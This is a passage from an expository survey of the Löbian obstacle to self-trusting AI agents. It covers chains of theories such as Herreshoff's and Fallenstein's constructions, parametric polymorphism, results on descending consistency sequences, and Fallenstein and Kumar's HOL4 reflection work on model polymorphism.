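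Whether warranted statements are true depends on the base theory. Weaver proves that if S is sound and φ is a false statement of arithmetic, the extended theory proves none of φ, Wφ, WWφ and so on. It is not enough for S to be consistent. For example, if PA is consistent, so is the theory S obtained by adding the false axiom "PA proves 0 = 1" to PA. The extended theory then proves W(0 = 1). Every statement follows from 0 = 1, so every statement is warranted, and under the box rule the agent may write 3 and 5. Under the original rule it would leave the registers unchanged, because a consistent theory that contains PA never proves Good(3, 5). The box rule therefore builds the trust that the theory lacks into the rule of action, so the designer has to be sure that the axioms are true.

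### Successors that act

With the box rule, a parent doesn't have to recheck the proofs of Weaver's assistant, which proves theorems but may not act. The difficulty with the number of boxes returns for a successor that acts. The rule lets the successor write b if it proves Good(b) with any number of Ws in front, so the parent can conclude only that Good(b) holds with some number of Ws in front, but it needs a particular number.

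With fixed numbers, a parent that accepts nine Ws can build a successor that accepts eight, as it could with boxes. To get an endless chain, Weaver adds names κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, … to the theory, with an axiom κᵢ = κᵢ₊₁ + 1 for each i. We can subtract 1 from κ₁ as often as we like without reaching 0, so κ₁ is larger than every ordinary number. The addition is consistent if the base theory is, by the same argument that gave PA a nonstandard model. Agent i may act if it proves the statement "the goal will be achieved" with κᵢ Ws in front. Each agent can approve the next because κᵢ₊₁ is one less than κᵢ. All the agents use the same theory, so they lose no mathematical strength, unlike the successors in the tower.

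Before it activates a successor, each agent must prove that the successor will act only on such proofs and will take some action. Activating another successor counts as an action, so these conditions allow every agent to pass the task to the next one, and the goal may never be achieved. If the chain starts at nine, the last agent has to prove the goal itself, but a chain that starts at κ₁ has no such agent.

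Weaver doubted that the problem could be solved without nonstandard numbers unless its description changed. In the interview with MIRI, he reports that Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong had since proved a theorem that makes this idea precise, and he connects it with the fear that a duplicate will delegate its task in turn, and so on without end. He thought that "something essential is missing" from the current description of the problem.

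### Weaker axioms of belief

Another proposal changes what the agent believes about its own beliefs. Philosophers and computer scientists often write Kφ for "the agent knows φ" and Bφ for "the agent believes φ". *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) shows that the usual axioms for K and B fail for an agent that can think about self-referential sentences.

The usual axioms for belief include close counterparts of the three derivability conditions. The agent believes every theorem of the logic, as in D1. If it believes φ → ψ and φ, it believes ψ, as in D2. If it believes φ, it believes that it believes φ, as in D3. Philosophers call this last principle positive introspection. With self-referential sentences, these axioms yield Löb's theorem for belief:

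B(Bφ → φ) → Bφ.

The standard logic of belief also has an axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction. This axiom is equivalent to B⊥ → ⊥, and the agent believes it because the agent believes every theorem. By Löb's theorem for belief, the agent then believes ⊥, which contradicts the axiom. The standard logics of knowledge fail too, because they have the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true, and they also contain or imply positive introspection.

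Ahrenbach therefore drops positive introspection. He keeps the axioms that knowledge is true, that knowledge implies belief and that beliefs are consistent, and adds a modest condition on belief. In one version, Reasonable Belief, an agent that believes φ does not believe that it fails to know φ. In a weaker version, Supported Belief, an agent that believes φ does not know that it fails to know φ. He gives a small model in which Löb's theorem for belief fails, and concludes that both logics are safe.

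That model contains no self-referential sentences, and adding them makes both logics inconsistent. Richard Montague published the argument in 1963, and Halbach and Horsten call it the simple knower paradox in *Self-Referential Gettier Sentences* (2021). Let G be a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know G". If the agent knows G, then G is true, so the agent does not know G. The agent therefore does not know G. This is equivalent to G, so we have proved G. But the agent knows every theorem, so it knows G, which is a contradiction. The argument uses only the axiom that knowledge is true and the rule that the agent knows every theorem, both of which Ahrenbach keeps. It does not use positive introspection.

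Giving up the axiom that knowledge is true does not save the version with Reasonable Belief either. In a footnote, Halbach and Horsten credit Jan Heylen with observing that another principle already leads to a contradiction for belief. This principle says that if an agent believes that it does not believe φ, then it does not believe φ. Ahrenbach's axioms imply it. Suppose an agent believes φ. By Reasonable Belief, it does not believe that it fails to know φ. But knowledge implies belief, so if the agent believed that it did not believe φ, it would also believe that it did not know φ. So an agent that believes φ does not believe that it lacks this belief.

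Now let H be equivalent to "the agent does not believe H". If the agent believes H, it also believes that it does not believe H, so by the principle it does not believe H. Therefore the agent does not believe H, which proves H. But the agent believes every theorem, so it also believes H, which is a contradiction.

One way out is to forbid self-referential sentences, but Ahrenbach rejects this as unsuitable for human-like agents. Another is to give up the rule that the agent knows every theorem, a rule that Halbach and Horsten regard as controversial. A person may never believe a theorem with such a strange proof, let alone know it.

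Neither option is available to an agent that acts on proofs in PA, for which "believes φ" means that PA proves φ. The self-referential sentences come from the diagonal lemma. The counterparts of the rule and of positive introspection are D1 and D3, which hold because PA can check its own proofs, so we cannot remove them by choosing weaker axioms of belief. Ahrenbach's logics also contain no actions and no second agent, so even without self-reference, a parent could not use them to approve a successor that acts.

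## Chains of theories in which trust does not run out

The infinite sequence of theories U₀, U₁, U₂, … was inconsistent because PA could prove, for all n at once, that each theory proves the next one consistent. Herreshoff's repair makes each theory trust the next only on a condition that PA can prove for any particular n, but not for all n at once.

### Trust with a guard

Let Clear(n) be the statement that n is not the code of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. PA can prove or disprove Clear(n) for any given n. If ZFC is consistent, Clear(n) is true for every n, but PA cannot prove this general statement, because that would amount to proving ZFC consistent.

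The theory Hₙ consists of PA and, for every formula φ(x), the axiom

if Clear(n), then for all x, if φ(x) is provable in Hₙ₊₁, then φ(x).

Each theory's axioms refer to the next theory, as in the line of theories that failed. *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* (Stiennon, 2013) presents a proof, mainly by Will Sawin, that exactly one sequence of theories satisfies the unguarded definition.

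An agent that uses H₀ checks that 0 is clear and then has the whole soundness schema for H₁. It can then approve a successor that uses H₁. That successor checks that 1 is clear and can approve one that uses H₂. If ZFC is consistent, the agents never reach a number that fails the check.

The proof that these theories are consistent starts by imagining that ZFC is not. Some number then encodes a contradiction in ZFC. Say the first is 3. PA can refute Clear(3), so the extra axioms of H₃ have a false condition and add nothing to PA. H₂ is then PA with the soundness schema for PA, which is the theory T₁ from the tower. Similarly, H₁ is T₂ and H₀ is T₃. ZFC proves that every theory in the tower is sound, so H₀ is consistent. The same reasoning works wherever the first contradiction lies, and ZFC can carry it out. ZFC therefore proves

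if ZFC is inconsistent, then H₀ is consistent.

Suppose H₀ were inconsistent. Its proof of a contradiction could be verified in ZFC, and the statement above would then yield a proof in ZFC that ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC would be inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, H₀ is too, and so are the later theories, since H₀ proves everything they prove.

The successors also remain stronger than PA. Each Hₙ trusts a theory that contains PA, so each Hₙ contains T₁. Each then trusts a theory that contains T₁, so each contains T₂, and so on through every finite level of the tower. Every agent in the chain can prove, for example, that all Goodstein sequences reach 0.

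### What the guard costs

Every theory in the chain also proves the statement Z that ZFC is inconsistent, which is equivalent to "some number is not clear". Let A be the statement "for every n, Hₙ proves Z". We reason in PA and suppose that PA proves A.

1. Each Hₙ contains PA, so it proves A. In particular, it proves that Hₙ₊₁ proves Z.
2. If n is clear, Hₙ can verify that. Its axiom then lets it pass from "Hₙ₊₁ proves Z" to Z.
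3. If n is not clear, then n is an example that makes Z true, and Hₙ can verify that instead.
4. In both cases Hₙ proves Z, which gives us A.

So PA proves "if A is provable, then A". By Löb's theorem, PA proves A, and since PA is sound, every Hₙ proves Z.

Each theory in this argument proves Z because the next one does, and none of them produces a contradiction in ZFC. *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, Fallenstein's response to Weaver, contains a parable with the same structure. A mathematician insists that infinitely many people have proved a certain theorem. His proof uses the fact that his advisor proved it, hers uses the fact that her advisor did, and everyone's argument cites someone else. Fallenstein remarks that this cannot literally happen in a sound system of proof. It does happen in the theories Hₙ, which are consistent but unsound.

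An agent can lose a great deal by believing Z. In the example of the button that pays 1 if someone ever presses it, an agent that uses H₀ might build a machine that searches for a contradiction in ZFC and presses the button when it finds one. H₀ proves that the machine will press the button, so the agent considers building the machine as good as pressing the button now. But if ZFC is consistent, the machine searches forever and never presses the button.

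The damage is limited to claims that something exists or will happen. A consistent theory that contains PA never proves a false "for all" statement, meaning one that says a checkable property holds for all l. If the statement were false, PA could refute it by checking a counterexample, and the theory would be inconsistent. An agent in Herreshoff's chain can therefore rely on its proofs if its only goal is never to write a wrong pair into the registers.

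### A counter with an unknown value

Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism instead uses one theory for the whole chain. The name comes from programming languages, where a polymorphic function works the same way for every type of input. Similarly, a proof here has to work for every value of an unknown number κ.

The theory, which we call P, consists of PA, a new constant κ that stands for some natural number, and an axiom for every formula φ(x):

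if κ > 0, then for all x, if φ(x) is provable in P, then φ(x) holds with κ − 1 in place of κ.

P therefore trusts its own proofs, but each use of trust lowers the counter by one. If φ is a contradiction, the axiom becomes "if κ > 0, then P is consistent". If P proved κ > 0, it would therefore prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent.

It does not prove that, because its axioms are true whatever number κ stands for. We show this by induction on the value of κ.

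- If κ is 0, the condition κ > 0 is false, so every trust axiom holds automatically.
- Suppose all the axioms are true when κ is k. Then all the theorems of P are true when κ is k. For κ = k + 1, a trust axiom states that if P proves φ(x), then φ(x) holds when κ is k. We have just seen that it does, so the axioms are also true when κ is k + 1.

An agent that uses P and acts at time t has to prove that things will be safe from time t through time t + κ. It doesn't try to prove that the action is safe forever.

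Suppose that a moment is safe if the registers are either untouched or hold two numbers with sum 8 and product 12. At time 0 the parent leaves the registers alone and builds a successor, which will act at time 1 under the same rule. If the successor finds no suitable proof, it stops and leaves the registers as they are. The parent reasons in P:

1. The registers are untouched at time 0, so they are safe then.
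2. If the successor stops, they remain safe.
3. If the successor takes an action, then P proves that the registers will be safe from time 1 through time 1 + κ. This follows from the successor's code.
4. If κ > 0, the trust axiom lets the parent conclude that they will be safe from time 1 through time 1 + (κ − 1), which is time κ.
5. If κ = 0, the parent needs safety only at time 0, and line 1 supplies it.
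6. In every case, the registers are safe from time 0 through time κ.

The parent may therefore build the successor. At time 1 the successor proposes the numbers 2 and 6. It proves that they have the right sum and product, so the registers will be safe from then on, whatever κ is. If it had proposed 3 and 5, the registers would have been unsafe at time 1, and P would have had no proof.

The subtraction in the axiom matches the one time step that has passed. If κ is 2, the parent cares about times 0, 1 and 2. It reads the successor's theorem with κ = 1, so the theorem covers times 1 and 2. If the successor builds a third agent instead of writing the numbers, it trusts that agent's theorem in the same way. From the parent's point of view, the third agent's theorem has κ = 0 and covers only time 2. But all three agents use the same theory and the same rule, so they can keep building successors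 indefinitely.

The parent's theorem is true for every value of κ, so the registers will be safe forever. The parent cannot draw this conclusion itself, because P does not prove that its theorems hold for every κ.

### What an agent that uses κ believes

It is hard to say what such an agent thinks κ is. If κ were 1000 and the agent knew it, the agent could approve an action that ruins everything at step 1001. The rule protects us only because P sets no upper limit on κ. On a literal reading, the agent believes there is a last step it needs to care about. It also has to allow that κ might be 0. In that case its successor's reasoning may be worthless, but nothing the successor does matters to the agent.

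The belief is coherent if κ is the number of steps before the world ends and the world has the same chance of ending at every step, say 1 in 100. The successor's κ is one less than the parent's, but given that the world has lasted until the successor acts, the successor's κ has the same distribution as the parent's did at the start. Caring about the next κ steps is then a way of discounting the future. However, we would be giving the agent this belief because it makes the proofs work, whether or not the world is like that. An agent that learned more about when the world will end could no longer use the rule safely.

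P also proves no more ordinary arithmetic than PA does. If P proves a statement that does not mention κ, we can replace κ with 0 throughout the proof. Each trust axiom then begins with the false condition 0 > 0, so PA proves the axiom, and the whole proof becomes a proof in PA. The agents could start from ZFC instead of PA and keep all of ZFC's theorems, but their trust would never let them prove anything new about numbers.

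They could if we let them assume that κ is large. From κ > 0, P proves that PA is consistent, but such assumptions bring back the countdown. If a successor proves φ from the assumption κ > 4, then P proves "if κ > 4, then φ". The trust axiom turns this into a statement about κ − 1, so the parent needs κ − 1 > 4, which means assuming κ > 5. A parent that assumes κ > 5 can approve a successor that assumes κ > 4, but not one that also assumes κ > 5. MIRI's list of notes from December 2013 includes Fallenstein's *Decreasing mathematical strength in one formalization of parametric polymorphism*, and the version with assumptions about κ shows how such a decrease can arise.

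Vanessa Kosoy proposed a variant without the countdown. Her agent can query an oracle that answers yes to every question of the form "is κ greater than n?" The agent may take an action if P proves, for some n that the oracle has confirmed, that the action achieves the goal provided κ > n. The successor must prove its theorem with κ + 1 in place of κ, so the subtraction in the trust axiom restores the original statement. The goal no longer needs a time limit of κ steps.

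Soares suspected that these agents would fall into the procrastination paradox. Kosoy agreed, and suggested allowing only goals whose failure can always be detected after finitely many steps. Her agents also believe, wrongly, that κ is an ordinary finite number and hence that their line of successors will end. She tried to correct this by letting κ be an ordinal, but found an error and withdrew the proposal. An ordinal such as ω has no predecessor, so the κ − 1 in the axiom would be undefined.

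Fallenstein also worked on a version with ordinals, and Soares wrote up an early form of it as *Fallenstein's Monster*. It allows some goals that the agents must achieve eventually, as long as they commit to a deadline after a limited delay. Ordinals help because a counter that starts at ω + 3 can descend through ω + 2, ω + 1 and ω, but must then drop to a finite number, which can serve as the deadline.

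### Sound theories that trust each other about "for all" statements

At the workshop in December 2013, Paul Christiano and Fallenstein kept Herreshoff's guard and reduced the trust behind it. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, defines Fₙ as PA with the single extra axiom

if Clear(n), then Fₙ₊₁ is consistent.

The consistency proof is the same as the one for Herreshoff's theories, but with a simpler tower. If the first contradiction in ZFC had code 3, then F₃ would be equivalent to PA, F₂ to PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, and so on up to F₀. ZFC proves that all of these are consistent, and the rest of the argument is the same.

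This time the theories are also sound, because the only axiom Fₙ adds to PA states that Fₙ₊₁ is consistent, and we have just seen that this is true.

Because Fₙ proves that Fₙ₊₁ is consistent, an agent that reasons in Fₙ can trust Fₙ₊₁ about any statement of the form "for all l, ψ(l)", where a program can check ψ(l) for each l. Suppose Fₙ₊₁ proved such a statement and some l were a counterexample. Fₙ₊₁ could then check that l and prove that ψ(l) fails, which would make Fₙ₊₁ inconsistent. Fₙ can formalize this argument, so it proves that if Fₙ₊₁ proves the statement, then ψ(l) holds for all l.

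That is enough for a goal like "the AI never destroys the world", if a program can check whether the world still exists at step l. It also covers the registers, since Good(b) is a simple calculation. An agent that uses F₀ can approve a successor that uses F₁, which can approve one that uses F₂, and so on without end. But F₀ does not trust F₁ about claims that something will eventually happen.

### Discounted utility as a "for all" statement

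Fallenstein and Soares extend this to agents that compare expected utilities, provided they discount the future. Let a(t) be the expected payoff at step t if the agent takes the proposed action, and d(t) the expected payoff at step t if it takes the fallback. Both lie between 0 and 1. Each step has a weight γₜ, and the weights have a finite sum. The suggester has to prove

Σ γₜ a(t) ≥ Σ γₜ d(t),

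where both sums run over all future steps. No program can check a comparison of two infinite sums by adding up all the terms. But the comparison is equivalent to a statement about finite ones. For all M and N,

(sum of γₜ a(t) up to step M) + (sum of γₜ after step M) ≥ (sum of γₜ d(t) up to step N).

The left side is the action's total payoff through step M, plus what it would gain if every later payoff were the maximum, 1. The right side is the fallback's total payoff through step N. If the action is at least as good as the fallback overall, the left side is never less than the right. If the action is worse, the left side eventually falls below the right, because the weight remaining after step M shrinks towards 0 as M grows.

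For each M and N, the comparison is a finite calculation if the payoffs, the weights and the total weight are fractions that a program can compute. The sum of the weights after step M is the total minus the weights up to M.

In one example, a button gives a reward of 1 at every step from the moment someone presses it, and the steps have weights 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which add up to 2. The fallback is to press at step 0. An agent that waits at step 0 gets nothing for that step and at most 1 afterwards. An agent that presses at step 0 has already received 1 + 1/2 = 1.5 by step 1. The case M = 0, N = 1 therefore refutes the claim that waiting is as good, so no consistent theory that contains PA can prove it.

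With this change, an agent that uses Fₙ can conclude that any comparison its successor proves in Fₙ₊₁ is true. Fallenstein and Soares state that their earlier argument for approving a successor then works, but they omit the details for lack of space. In *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, Soares (2014) adapts that argument to environments described by causal graphs, which are diagrams of which events influence which. He simplifies the conditions and shows that graphs with a certain structure satisfy them.

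### How much the theories weaken

F₀ proves everything that F₁ proves, because the only axiom that F₁ adds to PA is a "for all" statement, and F₀ trusts F₁ about those. F₀ also proves that F₁ is consistent, which F₁ cannot prove. So each agent in the chain is a little weaker than its parent.

An agent that uses F₀ has a reason to hand over to one that uses the weaker theory F₁, because it can approve that agent but not another that uses F₀. The objection that a stronger theory is available would also count against every sound theory we might choose, since adding the statement that the theory is consistent always gives a stronger one.

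The weakening is also slight. Logicians measure a theory's strength by an ordinal, roughly the point beyond which the theory cannot prove that descending sequences end. The ordinals of F₀, F₁, F₂, … never increase, and a sequence of ordinals cannot decrease forever, so from some point on they are all the same. Fallenstein conjectures that they all equal the ordinal of PA.

The agents therefore start with little more than PA, and none of them can prove that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. The lengths of these sequences grow faster than the running time of any program that PA can prove halts on every input, and adding true "for all" statements to PA does not raise that limit. Herreshoff's agents have Goodstein's theorem, but they have it together with Z.

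The reference to ZFC is only a convenience. Fallenstein points out that the guard can instead check whether n encodes a contradiction in F₀ itself. To believe that the theories are consistent, we then need to believe only in PA, PA with the axiom that PA is consistent, and the theories we get by repeating that step.

### How far endless trust can go

Herreshoff's theories trust each other completely and are unsound, while Fallenstein's are sound and trust each other only about "for all" statements. Logicians had studied both kinds of sequence. In *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, Łełyk and Walsh (2025) credit Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay with a computable sequence of sound theories in which each proves the next one consistent. They also present a sequence by Albert Visser that is very close to Herreshoff's, and a version of it with the same kind of guard.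 Some such device is unavoidable, because Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay showed that there is no computable sequence of consistent theories for which PA can prove, for all n at once, that each theory proves the next one consistent.

There is also a construction between these two. A theory is 1-consistent if it proves no false statement of the form "for every k there is an l such that a checkable property holds". Statements of this form include every claim that something will eventually happen. Fedor Pakhomov and James Walsh showed that there is a computable sequence of 1-consistent theories, each of which proves the next one 1-consistent. In Łełyk and Walsh's construction of such sequences, the guard tests whether the existence claims established by the first n proofs of a certain stronger theory are all true. A program can confirm this for any n by finding the examples, provided the stronger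 theory proves no false existence claims.

Agents that use such a sequence can trust their successors to press a button eventually, but they cannot all put it off. If the first agent waits because its theory proves that a later agent will press the button, then a later agent does press it, since the theory proves no false claim of that kind. At some point an agent's suggester must fail to produce a proof that justifies more waiting, and that agent presses the button by default.

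The next stronger condition is 2-consistency, and Pakhomov and Walsh proved that there is no computable sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each proves the next one 2-consistent. A theory is 2-consistent if adding any true statement of the form "for every k there is an l such that a checkable property holds" creates no contradiction. Equivalently, the theory proves no false statement of the form "for every k there is an l such that for all m, a checkable property holds".

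The proof applies Gödel's theorem to the sequence itself. Let B be a basic theory of arithmetic, and let D be the statement that some program lists an infinite sequence of theories, all containing B, in which the first theory is 2-consistent and each theory proves that the next is 2-consistent. We reason in B with D as an extra axiom.

1. By D, there is such a sequence S₀, S₁, S₂, …. Remove S₀ from it.
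2. In the list that remains, every theory contains B and proves the next one 2-consistent. This fact has the form "for every place in the list there is a proof". It is true and S₀ is 2-consistent, so we can add it to S₀ without creating a contradiction.
3. S₀ already proves that S₁ is 2-consistent. With the added fact, it proves D, because the shorter list is a sequence of the required kind.
4. A consistent theory therefore contains B and proves D, so B with the axiom D is consistent.

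B with the axiom D now proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent, and D is false. For 1-consistent theories the argument fails at step 2, because 1-consistency guarantees only that we can add true "for all" statements.

A theory that has the whole soundness schema for the next theory also proves that the next theory is 2-consistent. In any computable chain where each theory proves this about the next, at least one theory proves something false, so no guard could have made Herreshoff's chain sound.

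Łełyk and Walsh allow the theories' descriptions of each other to be uncomputable. Sequences of 2-consistent theories then exist under some encodings, as do sequences for every higher level. These sequences would be of little use to agents, because a theory's guarantee about "the next theory" relies on a description that the theory cannot always match with the axioms its successor actually uses. If every theory could match them for a computable list of successors, the list would be a sequence of the kind that Pakhomov and Walsh ruled out.

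In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver calls the two constructions in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper clever, but finds that they have "a nonstandard flavor". Since Hₙ proves Z, every model of Hₙ contains an element that codes a contradiction in ZFC. That element is larger than every ordinary number, and within the model the chain of trust ends there. Parametric polymorphism likewise relies on a counter that is supposed to reach 0 but never does in practice. Weaver's own numbers κᵢ have the same character, and he doubts that a solution could avoid it. The theorem about 2-consistency largely supports his doubt for complete trust, but Fallenstein's theories show that ordinary numbers are enough if the agents need to trust each other only about "for all" statements.

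### Theories that prove their own consistency

All of these chains are built on the assumption that a theory cannot prove its own consistency. Gödel's theorem establishes this only for theories with enough arithmetic, and since the 1990s the logician Dan Willard has constructed weaker theories that prove their own consistency.

Willard's theories take operations such as subtraction and division as basic, because these never produce a number larger than their inputs. The theories can still express "x + y = z" as a relation between three numbers, but they do not prove that a sum or a product always exists. For a theory to prove its own consistency for ordinary proofs, Willard had to drop even the statement that every number x has a successor x + 1. For a more restrictive kind of proof, he could keep the statement that sums always exist and drop only the one about products.

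Each of Willard's theories contains an axiom stating that the theory is consistent. In PA, such an axiom would produce a contradiction. The usual argument for the contradiction takes a proof of φ and constructs a longer proof, with a larger code, that φ is provable. A theory that cannot prove that larger numbers exist cannot carry out this construction in general, so the argument fails. Despite this limitation, Willard's theories may also include suitably translated versions of all the "for all" statements that PA proves.

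An agent and its successor could then share one theory that proves itself consistent, so the theory would not get weaker from one generation to the next. However, the step from consistency to trust also needs growth. The argument in F₀ that a statement proved by F₁ has no counterexample relied on the fact that any counterexample would give rise to a proof, whose code is generally much larger than the counterexample. An agent whose theory lacks growth cannot take this step in general. Such a theory also cannot prove that every moment has a next one, which is a problem for an agent that plans for an unlimited line of successors.

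### The four requirements

The table compares the three constructions, with Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's four requirements in its last four rows.

| | Herreshoff's Hₙ | Parametric polymorphism | Fallenstein's Fₙ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the chain endless? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Are the theories sound? | No, each proves that ZFC is inconsistent | Yes, for every value of κ | Yes |
| What does an agent trust its successor about? | Everything | Everything, but with κ − 1 for κ, and only if κ > 0 | "For all" statements |
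| Indefinite tiling | Yes, but unreliable for goals that something must eventually happen | For goals about the next κ steps | For goals that are "for all" statements, including discounted utility |
| Coherent general beliefs | About the next theory's proofs | About its own proofs, with κ − 1 for κ, if κ > 0 | About the next theory's proofs of "for all" statements |
| Trust in later conclusions | If the later self uses the next theory | From the next step on | If the later self uses the next theory, for "for all" statements |
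| Equal trust in other machines | Only if they use later theories | From the next step on | Only if they use later theories, for "for all" statements |

The requirement of equal trust in other machines exposes a weakness that all three share. Suppose two machines both use F₅ and one of them finds a useful "for all" lemma. The other must check the proof before accepting it, although it would accept the same lemma at once from a machine that uses F₆. The machine that uses F₆ would also have to check the proof if the lemma came from a machine that uses F₅. An agent in such a chain can therefore trust its descendants, but not its parent or another agent that uses the same theory.

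With parametric polymorphism the twins do use the same theory, but neither can act immediately on the other's proof. If another machine reports a proof that 2 × 6 = 12, the agent can conclude only that the equation holds if κ > 0. To write the numbers now, it has to show that the registers will be safe even if κ = 0, which requires its own proof.

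## The attempt to build a self-verifying agent in a theorem prover

The endless chains of theories were constructed on paper, where a proof can leave out details that a working agent would need. Around 2015, Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, a computer scientist at Cambridge, began to implement a relative of parametric polymorphism, the method with the unknown counter κ. Fallenstein explains in MIRI's *New paper* that people who study only the mathematics may have a poor idea of where the engineering difficulties lie.

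### What a theorem prover checks

The attempt used HOL4, a theorem prover for higher-order logic (HOL). Variables in PA range only over numbers, but in HOL they can also range over functions and sets. Every expression has a type. The basic types are bool, which contains the two truth values, and ind, an infinite type of "individuals". For any two types, there is also a type of functions from one to the other.

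Users of HOL4 can write proof-searching programs as complicated as they like, because only the kernel, a small part of the system, can create an object of type "theorem", and it does so only by applying the rules of the logic. A bug in a search program may prevent it from finding a proof, but cannot produce a false theorem. The suggester and the verifier divide the work in the same way.

The kernel itself can still have bugs. Early versions of HOL sometimes failed to rename variables during a substitution. For example, "there is a number y different from x" is true for every x, but replacing x with y without first renaming the original y gives the false statement "there is a number y different from y". HOL Light, a relative of HOL4, has a kernel of about 400 lines. To check it for such errors, Harrison used HOL Light to verify a detailed model of the kernel, leaving out the rules for definitions,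 in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006).

Because of Gödel's second theorem, Harrison could not expect to prove in HOL that HOL is consistent. Instead, he used ordinary HOL to prove the consistency of a version of HOL that lacks the axiom that ind is infinite, and he used HOL with one extra axiom to prove the consistency of full HOL.

The difference comes from the size of the models. If ind has only one element, every type built from it and bool is finite, and all these types fit into one infinite set, which ordinary HOL provides. If ind is infinite, the type of sets of individuals is larger than ind, the type of sets of those sets is larger still, and so on. HOL cannot prove that any single set is large enough to contain them all, so Harrison's extra axiom asserts that one exists.

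A kernel bug could in principle have produced the theorem that the kernel is correct. Harrison thought it unlikely that a bug nobody had seen elsewhere would show up only in this proof, and noted that a different prover, Isabelle, could recheck the proof.

In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues added the rules for definitions. They proved in HOL4 that whatever HOL derives from some axioms is true in every model of those axioms. This does not conflict with Gödel's theorem, because the result would hold even if the axioms had no model, and a proof of consistency needs one. They also produced a kernel in CakeML, a programming language defined precisely in HOL, and proved that the kernel follows the rules.

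### A copy of the logic inside the logic

When HOL4 proves a statement about numbers, we learn something about numbers. When the formalised copy of HOL proves it, we learn only that a certain string of symbols has a derivation. Fallenstein and Kumar, in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, wrote a program that gets from the second fact to the first. They call the logic they work in outer HOL and the formalised copy inner HOL. If ⌜φ⌝ is the inner copy of a statement φ, the argument is:

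1. If inner HOL proves ⌜φ⌝, then ⌜φ⌝ is true in every model of inner HOL, by Kumar and colleagues' theorem.
2. There is a model in which ⌜φ⌝ is true exactly when φ holds.
3. So if inner HOL proves ⌜φ⌝, then φ.

Most of the work goes into step 2. The model consists of sets, so every outer object that φ mentions needs a set to represent it. Any one-to-one representation works for numbers, but functions and truth values need particular representations because inner HOL fixes what they are. For example, a function is a set of pairs of inputs and outputs.

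The program works upwards from the smallest parts of φ. For example, if the inner symbol x denotes the representative of the number x, and the inner symbol for "add 1" denotes the representative of that function, the program proves that ⌜x + 1⌝ denotes the representative of x + 1. It continues in this way until it proves a theorem about the whole statement, which is step 2.

The symbol for "add 1" comes from a definition, and a model might give it another meaning. The program therefore replays the user's definitions in inner HOL and adjusts the model after each one. According to MIRI, polymorphic symbols, which apply to every type, caused the most important difficulty that the earlier theory had not made obvious. For example, the symbol for the length of a list has infinitely many versions, one for each type of list. The program adjusts only the finitely many versions that φ uses, and it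 labels representatives with their types to distinguish the versions.

The result is an instance of the soundness schema for inner HOL. The program can prove such instances for true statements, such as "for all t, 0 ≠ t + 1", and for false ones, such as "for all t, 1 ≠ t + 1", which fails when t is 0. By Löb's theorem, outer HOL must therefore have an assumption that inner HOL lacks.

### One more large cardinal each time

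The extra assumption is that some type μ is large enough to hold the model. Fallenstein and Kumar require its size to be a strongly inaccessible cardinal, which means that μ is uncountable, larger than the collection of all subsets of any smaller set, and not the union of a smaller number of smaller sets. Standard set theory, if consistent, cannot prove that such a size exists, because a set that large would provide a model of set theory, and set theory would then prove its own consistency.

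A weaker assumption would be enough for a model of HOL. Fallenstein and Kumar chose this one because set theorists have studied it thoroughly, which gives some assurance that the axioms for the model are reasonable.

An inner proof can use only the ordinary axioms of HOL, so it cannot use the new principle, which depends on μ. We cannot fix this by building the assumption into the statement, so that φ becomes "if μ is inaccessible, then ψ", because the model would have to contain a copy of μ, and μ would have to be smaller than itself. If φ mentions a different type ν, the model can contain a copy of ν, but outer HOL has to assume two inaccessible types, with ν smaller than μ. However often we repeat this, the outer logic needs one more inaccessible type than the inner logic, so we get another tower with a countdown.

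### Model polymorphism

Fallenstein and Kumar use the example of an operating system to explain why repeated use of the reflection principle matters. The system must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. One safe design requires every new version to keep the old replacement mechanism, including its proof checker, unchanged. The designers then need the reflection principle only once, but the system can never improve that mechanism. A more general design accepts any new version that comes with a proof of its safety, whatever replacement mechanism it has. If the new version is equally general, its safety proof has to use the reflection principle too.

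Their solution, which Fallenstein and Soares had described earlier in 2015, leaves the number of large cardinals unspecified. Let LCA(0) mean that μ is at least as large as ind. Let LCA(t + 1) mean that μ is inaccessible and has a smaller subset that satisfies LCA(t). So LCA(t) assumes t inaccessible sizes, one inside another. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and every later version it permits, behaves safely through t updates. The system may install v only if it has a proof in HOL of

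for all t, if LCA(t), then Safe(t, v).

The initial version v₀ meets this condition too:

1. By inspecting the code, the designers prove that v₀ is safe until its first update, which is Safe(0, v₀).
2. If v₀ installs v, then inner HOL proves "for all t, if LCA(t), then Safe(t, v)".
3. The reflection principle turns this into "for all t, if LCA(t + 1), then Safe(t, v)".
4. If every version that v₀ can install is safe through t updates, v₀ is safe through t + 1. So if LCA(t + 1), then Safe(t + 1, v₀).
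5. Lines 1 and 4 together give "for all t, if LCA(t), then Safe(t, v₀)".

Line 5 has exactly the form that v₀ requires of a new version, so a successor can use the same mechanism, and so can every version after that. Reflection uses up one inaccessible size, but v has one fewer update to cover than v₀, much as the subtraction from κ matched the passing of one time step. The technique is called "model polymorphism" roughly because the proof may use a slightly different model for each t.

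The large cardinals do not help a new version justify the actions it takes before its next update. For t = 0, the condition requires a proof of Safe(0, v) from LCA(0), which assumes no inaccessible cardinals.

To conclude that v₀ is safe through any number of updates, we also have to accept LCA(t) for every t. An inaccessible cardinal with infinitely many smaller inaccessible cardinals would be enough. Fallenstein and Kumar mention a Mahlo cardinal, a much stronger assumption that is not uncommon in set theory.

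The theorem prover Milawa already lets users replace its entire proof checker. It requires a proof that the old checker could have proved everything the new one accepts, so a replacement can allow shorter proofs but not new theorems. Fallenstein and Kumar suggested a version of HOL that would require only a proof that whatever the new checker accepts is true.

### Botworld

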